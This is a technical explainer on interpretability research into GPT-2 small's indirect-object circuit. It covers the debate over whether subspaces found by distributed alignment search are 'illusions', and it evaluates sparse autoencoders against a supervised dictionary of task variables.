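The patch along a single direction *v* extends to a subspace of several dimensions. Let the columns of a matrix *V* be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The patch from prompt A into prompt B is then

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}}=\text{act}_B+VV^{\top}(\text{act}_A-\text{act}_B)$$

The matrix $VV^{\top}$ projects the difference between the two activations onto the subspace. If $V$ has one column, this is the patch along a single direction, while in the residual stream a $V$ with 768 columns makes the patch swap the whole activation.

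*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find such subspaces. The experimenter picks a variable that the model might compute and works out what the model should answer if that variable took the donor's value. DAS then adjusts *V* by gradient descent to make the patched model give that answer as reliably as possible. It does this by learning a rotation of the activation space and swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, while the model's weights stay fixed.

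For IOI, the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. Swapping the name order in the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers copy the repeated name. A patch that transfers this variable between ABBA and BABA prompts should do the same.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on several hundred pairs of prompts. Half the pairs used the same two names in both prompts, and half used four different names, so the search couldn't succeed by learning particular names. They tested the result on a sentence template, names, places and objects that were not in the training data. All their templates join the names with "and", so "second name" could equally mean "name after 'and'".

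They measured a patch's effect mainly by the *fractional logit difference decrease*, the share of the model's logit difference that the patch removes. At 0% the patch does nothing, at 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They also counted how often the patched model predicted the wrong name.

### How a patch can succeed by accident

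A patch along *v* works only if the two prompts' activations differ along *v* and a change along *v* can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that *v* can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One is *causally disconnected*, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but no later part of the model uses it. The other is *dormant*, meaning that changing its value would change the output, but the value is the same on every ordinary prompt. Patching along either direction alone does nothing, but patching along their sum can change the answer.

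Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant. Prompt A produces the activation (1, 0), prompt B produces (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Now patch from A into B along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections of the two activations on *v* are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$:

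$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Neither prompt produces the state (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, while it is 0 for both prompts. The reverse patch, from B into A, gives (0, −1) and changes the output the other way. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would conclude that *v* encodes the difference between the prompts.

Patching the whole activation, by contrast, does not change the output, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the second coordinate at 0. The whole activation includes both the component along *v* and the component along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Patching only along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives (0, −1), which exactly cancels the effect of patching along *v*.

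A search that optimizes for large effects also tends to find such mixtures. If *v* makes an angle α with the disconnected axis, the patch moves the second coordinate by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, where *v* is an equal mixture of the two directions.

The MLPs of GPT-2 small have room for many disconnected directions. Each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns these into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the result. These make up the *null space* of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the directions perpendicular to it form the *row space*.

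### The same search in two places

Makelov and colleagues used the circuit of heads to choose where to search. The S-inhibition heads write the position signal at END in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers read it there in layers 9 and 10, so the signal must be in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP of layer 8 (MLP 8) lies between the two groups. It receives a stream that contains the signal, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it, so it was a likely place to find a misleading direction.

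Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction from the circuit, without any search on the model's answers. They computed how the difference between the name movers' attention scores for S and IO changes with the stream at END. The average gradient of this difference is the direction that shifts attention between the names most efficiently.

They then split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts, scaled the parts to length one, and patched along each one. The residual stream has no true null space because the later heads together read all of it, so they instead used the dimensions that don't affect the queries of the three name movers.

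| What the experimenter patches | Logit difference removed | Model predicts the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
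| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| its null-space part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Patching the direction in MLP 8 removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increases it. Most of the effect disappears without the direction's null-space part, although that part can't affect the output by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal blend of the two-dimensional case. The match isn't perfect because the row-space part still removes 13.5% of the logit difference, so it isn't completely dormant.

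The other two directions keep most of their effect when they lose their null-space parts. (The 111.5% with which the previous section compared the channels of Merullo and colleagues belongs to the gradient direction. It is a gradient of attention scores, and not, as stated there, a direction optimised for its effect on the answer.)

Makelov and colleagues also measured what MLP 8 writes along the gradient direction. In an ordinary run, this output differs only slightly between ABBA and BABA prompts, but after the patch it differs much more, and with the opposite sign. The patch therefore makes the MLP write a position signal that it doesn't normally write.

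In a further test, they made a copy of the MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size, and trained DAS on its hidden activations. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output the change that patching caused in the random copy's output. The direction DAS found in the random copy removed even more of the logit difference than the one it found in the trained MLP. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's place in the network.

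A 100-dimensional subspace behaves in the same way. In MLP 8, DAS removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% after the experimenters separated the null-space and row-space parts so that one could no longer influence the other. In the residual stream, it removed 190% before the separation and 200% after.

### What a faithful direction has to show

Both searches succeeded by the measure that DAS optimises, so Makelov and colleagues looked for evidence of other kinds. The residual direction has the following in its favour:

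- The activations of ABBA and BABA prompts separate clearly along it. They also separate along the gradient direction, so the prompts differ in the very direction that the name movers read.
- It is close to that gradient direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Two random directions in the stream would typically score around 0.03.
- Of all the heads and MLPs that write at END, only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts along it for ABBA and BABA prompts.
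- DAS finds much the same direction when trained on only some of the S-inhibition heads.

They also looked at ordinary web text where the activation along this direction was unusually high or low, and recorded how removing it changed the name movers' attention. They give examples rather than statistics, so this is weaker evidence than the rest.

Where the two sites sit in the network helps explain the different results. Everything the model adds at END goes into the residual stream, so no earlier part can send the signal around a patch there. But the signal bypasses MLP 8, because the stream carries it directly from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming any result with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

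The residual direction refines the original account of the circuit, as do the channels of Merullo and colleagues. Replacing just one number at END makes the model predict the wrong name three times out of four. The direction in MLP 8 suggests that a component outside the circuit carries the signal, which would correct the original account, but the other experiments don't support this.

Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions in almost any MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit. For any direction in the stream, some hidden direction writes along it, because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank. If two kinds of prompt differ in the stream, they will usually also differ in the MLP's null space, because the nonlinearity roughly preserves the separation. Makelov and colleagues found direct evidence in two tasks, IOI and factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, and their general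 claim rests on the argument above.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. When they repeated the search, the patched model gave the intended answer in about 4% of cases for MLP 8 and 70% for the residual stream, and they too concluded that the MLP holds hardly any position information. They dispute what the direction in MLP 8 is an example of and whether the null-space test is sound.

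Makelov and colleagues illustrated their point with a toy network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. They treat the third number as the true carrier of *x* and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ as a misleading direction, though patching along either has the same effect. Wu and colleagues applied the null-space test to the true carrier. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and in their calculation patching along that part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject the true carrier.

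But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, and a patch requires a direction of length one. Scaled to that length, the row-space part keeps the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues scale their vectors, and they expect scaling to widen the gap, but here it closes the gap completely. The row-space part of the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because the network has a single output, so its row space is a line and both directions have the same row-space part. The example shows that the test is useless in this network, but not that it rejects true directions.

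A general calculation supports the test. Suppose the activations of two prompts differ by exactly *s* times a unit direction *v*, whose row-space part $v_r$ has length *r*. A patch along the scaled row-space part changes the MLP's output by

$$\left(s\,v\cdot\frac{v_r}{r}\right)W_{\text{out}}\frac{v_r}{r}=s\,W_{\text{out}}v_r=s\,W_{\text{out}}v$$

A patch along *v* itself does exactly this, so a direction along which the prompts really differ passes the test, however much of it lies in the null space. Wu and colleagues are right that faithful directions will usually have a null-space part, but that part doesn't make them fail. In practice the result holds only approximately, because real activations never differ along one direction alone.

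Makelov and colleagues themselves give a better reason to distrust the toy network. One can rotate its hidden axes so that the misleading direction takes over the role of the third number, and nothing in the network makes one set of axes more real than the other. In GPT-2 small, a similar redescription would have to mix the hidden neurons of MLP 8 with the stream that bypasses them. Makelov and colleagues decline to mix them because researchers have found that heads and MLPs perform different functions. That is a judgement about which units make good explanations, and someone who rejected it would have less reason to call the direction misleading.

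Wu and colleagues consider a 4% effect a failed search. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half without any change in the model's behaviour. For example, a patch that lowers Mary's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about 50% of the logit difference, but the model still answers Mary.

In that example the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01. On the prompts of Makelov and colleagues it averages about 3.3, and the patch in MLP 8 lowers it by roughly 1.5, which cuts the odds of Mary over John by a factor of more than four. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, when four heads normally write the signal together.

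Some of Wu and colleagues' own results show that counting changed answers can give a low score to a component that does have a role. When they trained DAS on each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. But when they trained on all the heads but one, leaving out either of these two lowered the score the most.

Wu and colleagues trained one direction on all 16 tokens before END at layer 7, scored 3%, and inferred that position information emerges only at layer 8. But Wang and colleagues had already changed this signal by patching heads in much earlier layers that write at S2. The score may be low because two of the four S-inhibition heads have already read from S2 by the end of layer 7.

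Still, someone who followed their standard of trusting only high scores would not have been misled by MLP 8. The risk is greater when a misleading direction also changes the answer, as it did for factual recall.

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this is overfitting, and that the search tests no hypothesis beyond "give the other prompt's answer". This criticism of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't apply to IOI, where the test prompts were new. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on IOI prompts with only two names, and found that overfitting was a concern but did not produce strong directions in unrelated layers.

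Wu and colleagues warn that activations can separate two kinds of prompt without affecting the output, so the plots of separated activations can't by themselves show such an effect. The central evidence on MLP 8 comes from an intervention that removes the null-space part, which by construction cannot affect the output.

Their broader objection is that the result is not an illusion, because the patch does change the output, and they see that as a discovery about the network's representations. Makelov and colleagues take a version of this seriously, in which MLP 8 might contain two real position signals that normally cancel, and the patch might isolate one of them. In the two-dimensional case, this only redescribes the same arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues think it is less plausible for GPT-2 small, because every MLP between two communicating heads would need such a pair. The random-weights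 experiment is a stronger reason to doubt it, because the pair appears without any training.

It is thus reasonable to call the conclusion that MLP 8 passes on the name's position an "illusion", and Wu and colleagues also reject that conclusion. But the word fits poorly for the direction's effect, which is real, and for the mere presence of a null-space part, since faithful directions have one too.

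### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

The residual direction has an oddity of its own. It removes 140.7% of the logit difference, and a patch of the whole stream, which contains that direction, removes only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, a patch along a unit direction *d* has the effect

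$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

The effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In the two-dimensional case, Δ is (2, 0) and *w* is (0, 1). The full patch has no effect, while a patch along the misleading direction has an effect of 1 and a patch along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1. A patch along one direction can also have a larger effect than the full patch when there is a genuine signal. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1). A patch along Δ has an effect of 1, the same as the full patch, while a patch along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.207.

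Training that keeps rewarding larger effects selects the halfway direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last state before the output in 14 models, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual loss, DAS produced a much larger effect than that on most tasks. When they changed only the loss, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, DAS came close to that effect.

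The extra 17 percentage points of the residual direction are therefore no evidence that it isolates the position signal more cleanly than the whole stream does. Similarly, the 190% for 100 dimensions doesn't show that the signal needs that many. It is more useful to test whether patching the whole component has any effect, which requires only one patch and no training. Patching the whole residual stream has an effect, but patching the whole of MLP 8 does not.

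Tanyel and Ayvaz also searched for directions at single positions inside the network. There too, DAS usually had a larger effect than patching the whole state, sometimes even where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. This is a reason for caution about directions learned in the residual stream, even though searching there avoids the large null space of an MLP.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a search for a direction can mislead. Its example is a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. If a direction combines this neuron with the model's direction for number, replacing the value along that direction for "man" with the value for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model normally uses the direction for number, unlike the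 dormant direction of Makelov and colleagues. The paper reports such features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps slightly more flexible than the rotations of standard DAS. The best evidence against this problem for the IOI residual direction is that ABBA and BABA prompts already differ along the gradient direction, which no search had fitted to the answers.

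### How often it happens, and what might prevent it

False successes are hard to count because nobody knows a trained model's true mechanism in advance. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were silent on all test prompts, and the experimenters could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. When DAS searched models whose planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on a task with "he" and "she" relied mainly on those pathways.

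On this task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation is from ordinary activations did worse than guessing at detecting such patches. Liu and Chen had more success by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared.

They tested unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models on tasks including IOI, and found that at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is mildly reassuring about the residual direction, but it is little evidence about MLP 8, because they patched the residual stream. The method is also weak when a pathway keeps every neuron within its normal range. In that case, it did little better than guessing on the "he" and "she" task in GPT-2 small.

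Several groups have proposed repairs to DAS. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2 small, this cut the share of DAS's successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when they barred the search from the directions that really carry the variable, DAS still reported false successes despite the penalty.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides an activation into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible and examines the effect of patches only afterwards, so its search does not reward large effects. In the two-dimensional case, the values along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are always equal, so each determines the other and the method would not produce this division. This supports the approach, but a test on MLP 8 would be more convincing.

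A simpler safeguard comes from *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of grammar in language models that trains a second DAS direction for every site, with the labels flipped. By the formula of Tanyel and Ayvaz, the largest effects that a single direction can have for one pair of prompts, toward the intended answer and away from it, are

$$\tfrac12\left(w\cdot\Delta\pm\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

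The flipped search does exactly as well as the original if the output doesn't depend on the difference between the prompts, so that $w\cdot\Delta$ is zero, and it finds nothing if the output depends only on the component along that difference. For IOI, the flipped goal would be to make the model more confident in Mary when the donor's position signal points to John. If Makelov and colleagues are right, this search should work about as well as the original in MLP 8 and much worse in the residual stream.

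## Do learned dictionary features match the variables of the task?

Makelov and colleagues had to name a variable, the order of the names, before they could search for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels, so nobody knows in advance which features it should find. The same three researchers, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), built a reference dictionary from labelled IOI prompts and measured how close SAEs come to it in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. SAEs trained on IOI prompts came fairly close in places, while SAEs trained on ordinary text did badly. Even a good match would be hard to interpret, because the labels came from Wang and colleagues' account of the heads.

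### A dictionary built from labels

Each prompt gets three labels: its IO name, its S name and its order (ABBA or BABA). Take one activation *a*, such as the 64 numbers that head 9.9 outputs at END. The *supervised dictionary* approximates it as an average plus one vector for each label:

$$a\approx\bar a+u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}+u_{\text{S}=\text{John}}+u_{\text{ABBA}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over all IOI prompts. Each of the other vectors is a difference between two averages, for example

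$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}\left[a\mid\text{IO}=\text{Mary}\right]-\bar a$$

The method needs no gradient descent. It uses a fixed strength for each vector, whereas an SAE computes a new strength for every token. A fixed strength suits this task because Mary either is the indirect object or isn't.

If an activation contains no linear information about a label, the average activations for the label's different values are equal, and the label's vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows. Where each variable appears therefore depends on the activations, even though the experimenter chooses the variables.

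The average $\bar a$ contains everything IOI prompts have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice. The supervised dictionary therefore describes which name is repeated and where it first appeared, but not how the heads represent the repetition itself. Wang and colleagues had averaged over prompts with three different names so that their average would not contain this information.

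Makelov and colleagues computed these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, using 20,000 prompts, and checked them on another 5,000.

### Swapping one name

To change the IO name from Mary to Anna inside the model, subtract one vector and add another:

$$a_{\text{edited}}=a-u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}+u_{\text{IO}=\text{Anna}}$$

Here is an invented case with two dimensions. Let the average be (1, 1), and let the vectors for Mary as IO, John as S and ABBA be (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). They sum to (2, 3). Suppose the real activation is (2.1, 2.8), so the dictionary misses (0.1, −0.2). If Anna's vector is (−1, 1), the edit gives

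$$(2.1,\,2.8)-(2,\,0)+(-1,\,1)=(-0.9,\,3.8)$$

The edit keeps John, the order and the unexplained (0.1, −0.2) as they were.

Makelov and colleagues compared each edit with a patch that inserts activations from the real counterfactual prompt, "When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", into the original run. An edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the patch. They edited whole groups of heads at once, such as all the name movers and their backups. They computed all the edits before applying any, because a head in layer 10 already reacts to an edit in layer 9, and editing it again after that reaction can push its activation outside the normal range.

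Makelov and colleagues' edits agreed with the true counterfactual in more than 80% of cases for every label and every group of heads they tested. The edits to the S name are hard to judge, however, because making no edit often already agreed with the counterfactual. For example, if an edit makes the S-inhibition heads' outputs refer to Tom instead of John, the model should still answer Mary, as it does without the edit.

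When the edit changes the order, making no edit also agrees part of the time, because even patching the whole residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer in only about half of cases. Editing the IO name in the name movers' outputs is the cleanest test, because a successful edit has to produce a new name.

### How SAEs did on the same tests

Kissane and colleagues had trained one SAE on each layer's combined attention output. Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the queries, keys, values and outputs of individual heads. These per-head SAEs had 1,024 features each when trained on IOI prompts and 8,192 when trained on OpenWebText.

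**Reconstruction.** One part of this test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference survives. The other part removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the error term. If the reconstruction held everything that matters, this should do as much damage as mean ablation:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\left|LD_{\text{mean}}-LD_{\text{removed}}\right|}{\left|LD_{\text{mean}}-LD_{\text{original}}\right|}$$

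If the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 under mean ablation and 0.9 with the reconstruction removed, the score is 0.8, because the error term alone preserves a fifth of the performance that mean ablation removes. The supervised dictionary did well on both parts. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts did worse, though not drastically, and the SAEs trained on web text did notably worse still.

**Control.** An SAE may use several features for "Mary is the IO", or different ones in different sentences, so there is no obvious pair of vectors to swap. Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm choose. Given the original activation $a_s$ and the counterfactual one $a_t$, it looks for a set *R* of features to remove and a set *A* to add, at most *k* in total, that minimise

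$$\left\lVert a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i d_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i d_i-a_t\right\rVert$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the strengths of the features in the two activations. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm picks features greedily. It chooses afresh for each prompt and knows the activation it is aiming for, which is generous to the SAE.

With enough changes, though, any dictionary would pass, because the edit would simply replace the whole activation. So they also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit throws away. Each feature's share is

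$$\text{weight}_i=\frac{(f_i d_i)\cdot(\hat a-b)}{\lVert\hat a-b\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat a$ is the reconstruction and *b* the SAE's constant. The shares add up to 1, and an edit that removes a total near 1 has changed Mary by discarding John and the order as well.

In the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, changing two to six features could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the IO name. In the SAEs trained on web text, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more features, and some of these edits discarded nearly the whole reconstruction.

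As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained another set of SAEs on IOI prompts but froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so learning the directions helps. But for editing IOI prompts, they gave about as much control as SAEs trained on 250 million activations from general web text. This doesn't show that the web-text directions are no better than random, because the frozen SAEs, unlike the web-text ones, could learn from IOI prompts when to use each direction.

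The published version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) revises part of this conclusion. It adds two newer SAE designs. *Gated* SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, and *top-k* SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. When trained on IOI prompts, both were competitive with the supervised dictionary for edits that changed only two features. Standard SAEs were still markedly worse.

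| Dictionary | Learned from | Control over the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled IOI prompts | One vector out, one in; over 80% agreement |
| Gated and top-k SAEs | IOI prompts | Competitive with two changes |
| Standard SAEs | IOI prompts | Partial with two to six changes |
| Standard SAEs, random frozen directions | IOI prompts | About as poor as the web-text SAEs |
| Standard SAEs | Web text | Often 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect |

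The top-k SAEs succeeded partly because of prior knowledge about the task. Makelov and colleagues set them to use three features per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Someone studying a task with unknown variables would not know that number. Training only on IOI prompts also steers the SAE toward the differences that matter for the task, since little else varies.

The web-text result may be too pessimistic, because the researchers had not tuned those SAEs exhaustively and between 20% and 90% of the features were almost never active. A small experiment on another task suggests that a newer design, the top-k SAE, doesn't automatically close the gap. The SAEs were trained on the general training text of a four-layer model that writes children's stories. Changing two to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of a supervised edit, but these SAEs used 32 or 64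 features per activation, so even eight was a small share.

**Interpretability.** The researchers scored how well a label fits a feature by its *F1 score*. *Precision* is the share of the prompts activating the feature that fit the label, and *recall* is the share of the prompts fitting the label that activate the feature:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

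If Mary is the indirect object in 100 prompts, and a feature is active on 90 of these and on 10 others, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.9. An F1 score of 0.8 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least two-thirds.

Many features in both kinds of SAE scored above 0.8 for some label. The program picked the best-fitting label for each feature from candidates that included the three variables, combinations of a name with its place, the usual gender of a name, and sets of up to ten names (30 for the web-text SAEs). When the best label is a set of names, it confirms that the feature depends on the IO name, but the reason those names belong together may still be unclear.

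One feature in the output of head 9.9 scored 0.86 for a set of 23 names, 12 of which begin with E, including Emily, Ethan and Elijah. On web text, what seems to be the same feature is active just before words that begin with E, when such a word has occurred earlier. The list of candidates didn't include initial letters, so the program could only approximate this feature with a set of names.

The labels have some causal support. In the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, keeping only the features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features destroyed much of it. In these SAEs, edits that used the features with the best labels also worked nearly as well as edits that could use any feature.

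### When an SAE misses one variable and shreds another

The queries of name mover 10.0 at END contain all three variables, which makes them a hard test for an SAE. Both the IO name and the S name matter there, since ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

SAEs trained on these queries found features for up to 85% of the IO names but for at most 22 of the 216 S names. Makelov and colleagues call this *feature occlusion*. They tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 features, penalties that varied by a factor of 100, and 100,000 training prompts (more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of the three labels), but most S names still had no feature.

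A possible cause is that the supervised vectors for IO names are slightly longer than those for S names. When the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vectors from the queries and trained new SAEs, the number of S features rose steadily. Random vectors with the same two average lengths produced a similar pattern, though it faded when a lower F1 score counted as success.

The training objective makes it plausible that a small difference in a component's length matters. A standard SAE minimizes squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of its active features. In a simplified case, giving a component of length *m* its own feature reduces the error by $m^2$ and adds $\lambda m$ to the penalty. With $\lambda=2$, this lowers the loss by 3 for a component of length 3, but by only 1.25 for one of length 2.5, which is 17% shorter. The objective doesn't measure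 whether the component affects the model's answer.

The order of the names had the opposite problem. Two features should be enough to represent its two values, but the SAEs typically split it into ten or more. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no meaning in them. They call this *over-splitting*. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different prompts found order features that resembled each other more than chance would predict, so over-splitting is not just an accident of training.

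An artificial example shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. The activations form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2 and the scatter around each centre has variance 1 in every dimension. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each cloud. Makelov and colleagues constructed an SAE with 1,000 random features, each pointing toward a random location in the clouds, and it had a lower total loss than the best two-feature SAE at every penalty they tried.

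This happens partly because the scatter has a typical length of 10, five times that of $\mu$. Knowing which cloud a point belongs to removes only a small part of the reconstruction error, and features that happen to match some of the scatter remove more. An SAE trained to reconstruct everything can therefore reduce its error by splitting a variable that the model may treat as one. Makelov and colleagues add that this need not be a failure, since a binary variable may not be part of the most compact description of the activations.

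### New details about the heads

Like Kissane and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues decomposed a name mover's attention score into pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Using the supervised dictionary, they found that only three kinds of pair had a clear effect in head 10.0: S name with S name, order with order, and IO name with IO name. Wang and colleagues' account predicts the effects of the first two, but the IO pair lowers the attention to Mary, the name the head is supposed to find.

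Heads 9.6 and 9.9, the two name movers in the layer before head 10.0, copy the IO name ("Mary") to END, where head 10.0 reads it into its query. This lowers the head's attention to Mary's name as well as John's, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that it effectively relies on the order alone to choose between them. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 do not show this negative IO effect.

This refines the original account, which treated the three name movers as doing the same job. It also resembles copy suppression by the negative name movers. If the refined account is right, ablating heads 9.6 and 9.9 should make head 10.0 attend more to Mary, which would explain some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw among the late heads. Their experiment can't test this because it removed all three name movers together.

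The SAEs suggested several further details:

- The duplicate token heads in layer 0 have almost only features for the S name, and head 3.0 also has features for position.
- The induction heads differ. Features of heads 5.5 and 5.8 are active when the IO name comes first, those of head 6.9 depend on which name comes second, and head 5.9 has some position features that don't distinguish IO from S.
- Head 7.3 is the only head with many features for the gender of a name.
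- The values of the name movers mainly have features for names, and their keys have features for position and for a name in a particular position.
- The queries of the name movers seem to have only features for the order.

Most of these are observations about when features are active, so they are weaker evidence than the result on head 10.0. The first seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the heads at S2 pass on hardly any information about the name. Both can be true, since these heads may copy "John" to S2 without the S-inhibition heads depending on the copy.

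The last item needs even more caution. The same researchers found features for most IO names in head 10.0's queries, and also found S names there that the SAEs missed. So the model may still use the S name in a name mover's queries even if an SAE has no S features there, as Wang and colleagues' patches of the S-inhibition heads suggest.

The features in the keys are consistent with those of Kissane and colleagues, who found features there for "the name after 'and'". But features for a name in a particular position may be a product of the SAE's penalty on total feature strength. If the model adds a name vector of length 3 to a perpendicular position vector of length 4, two separate features have a total strength of 7, while one feature for the combination has a strength of 5. With a large enough dictionary, the penalty favours the combination even if the model represents name and position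 separately.

### Can agreement do more than restate?

The IO name, the S name and the order are the variables of the head-level account, so one could object that a dictionary built from them can only repeat that account, and that an SAE scores well only if it fits that account. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of variables may be subjective and that many other sets might fit the model equally well. They warn that an SAE could then be judged by the wrong standard.

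Part of their defence is that the variables had to pass tests that others fail. When they instead labelled each prompt by its first, second and third names, the resulting dictionary approximated the activations poorly, even though these labels completely determine the prompt's IO, S and order. This is probably because the order depends on whether the third name equals the first or the second, and a sum of one vector for each name can't express that comparison. The failure therefore suggests that these heads hold the result of the comparison, as Wang and colleagues had already found.

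They also tried a more flexible set that gives each name a different vector for each order. It can imitate the original three variables by adding half of the order vector to each name:

$$u_{\text{Mary, ABBA}}=u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}+\tfrac12u_{\text{ABBA}}$$

The more flexible variables could also represent a head writing "John, second" in a way unrelated to how it wrote "John, first", but the heads showed little of this. Reconstructions from the simpler variables explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the more flexible reconstructions, with the lowest figure for the outputs of the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had found that the name and position signals roughly add up in their effect on the logit difference. Here they also add up inside the heads, which the earlier result didn't establish. Using separate vectors for the gender of names brought no further benefit.

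Makelov and colleagues also defend the tests. The reconstruction test uses no variables. The control test can use any features, whatever they mean, so an SAE with unfamiliar features can still pass. And people would want to change the IO name, so it is useful to know whether a dictionary lets them do so, even if the model's own features are different.

But as the published version acknowledges, the control test still relies on the variables to define the counterfactual prompts it compares against. An SAE gets credit for changing the order, but not for separating two properties that the prompts never separate.

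Their templates all join the names with "and", so labels for "first or second name" and for "before or after 'and'" would produce the same vectors and the same scores, including the 80% agreement. No test on these templates could show which of the two the position signal encodes, so Kissane and colleagues' experiment of changing the word "and" was still needed.

The objection therefore applies to what a variable means, but not to its location or format. The supervised dictionary could not have shown that "order" was the wrong name for the position signal. The head-level account gave no reason to expect the IO name in head 10.0's queries, but the dictionary could detect it there, because the vectors for the name would otherwise have been close to zero.

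### SAE features, searched directions and plain neurons

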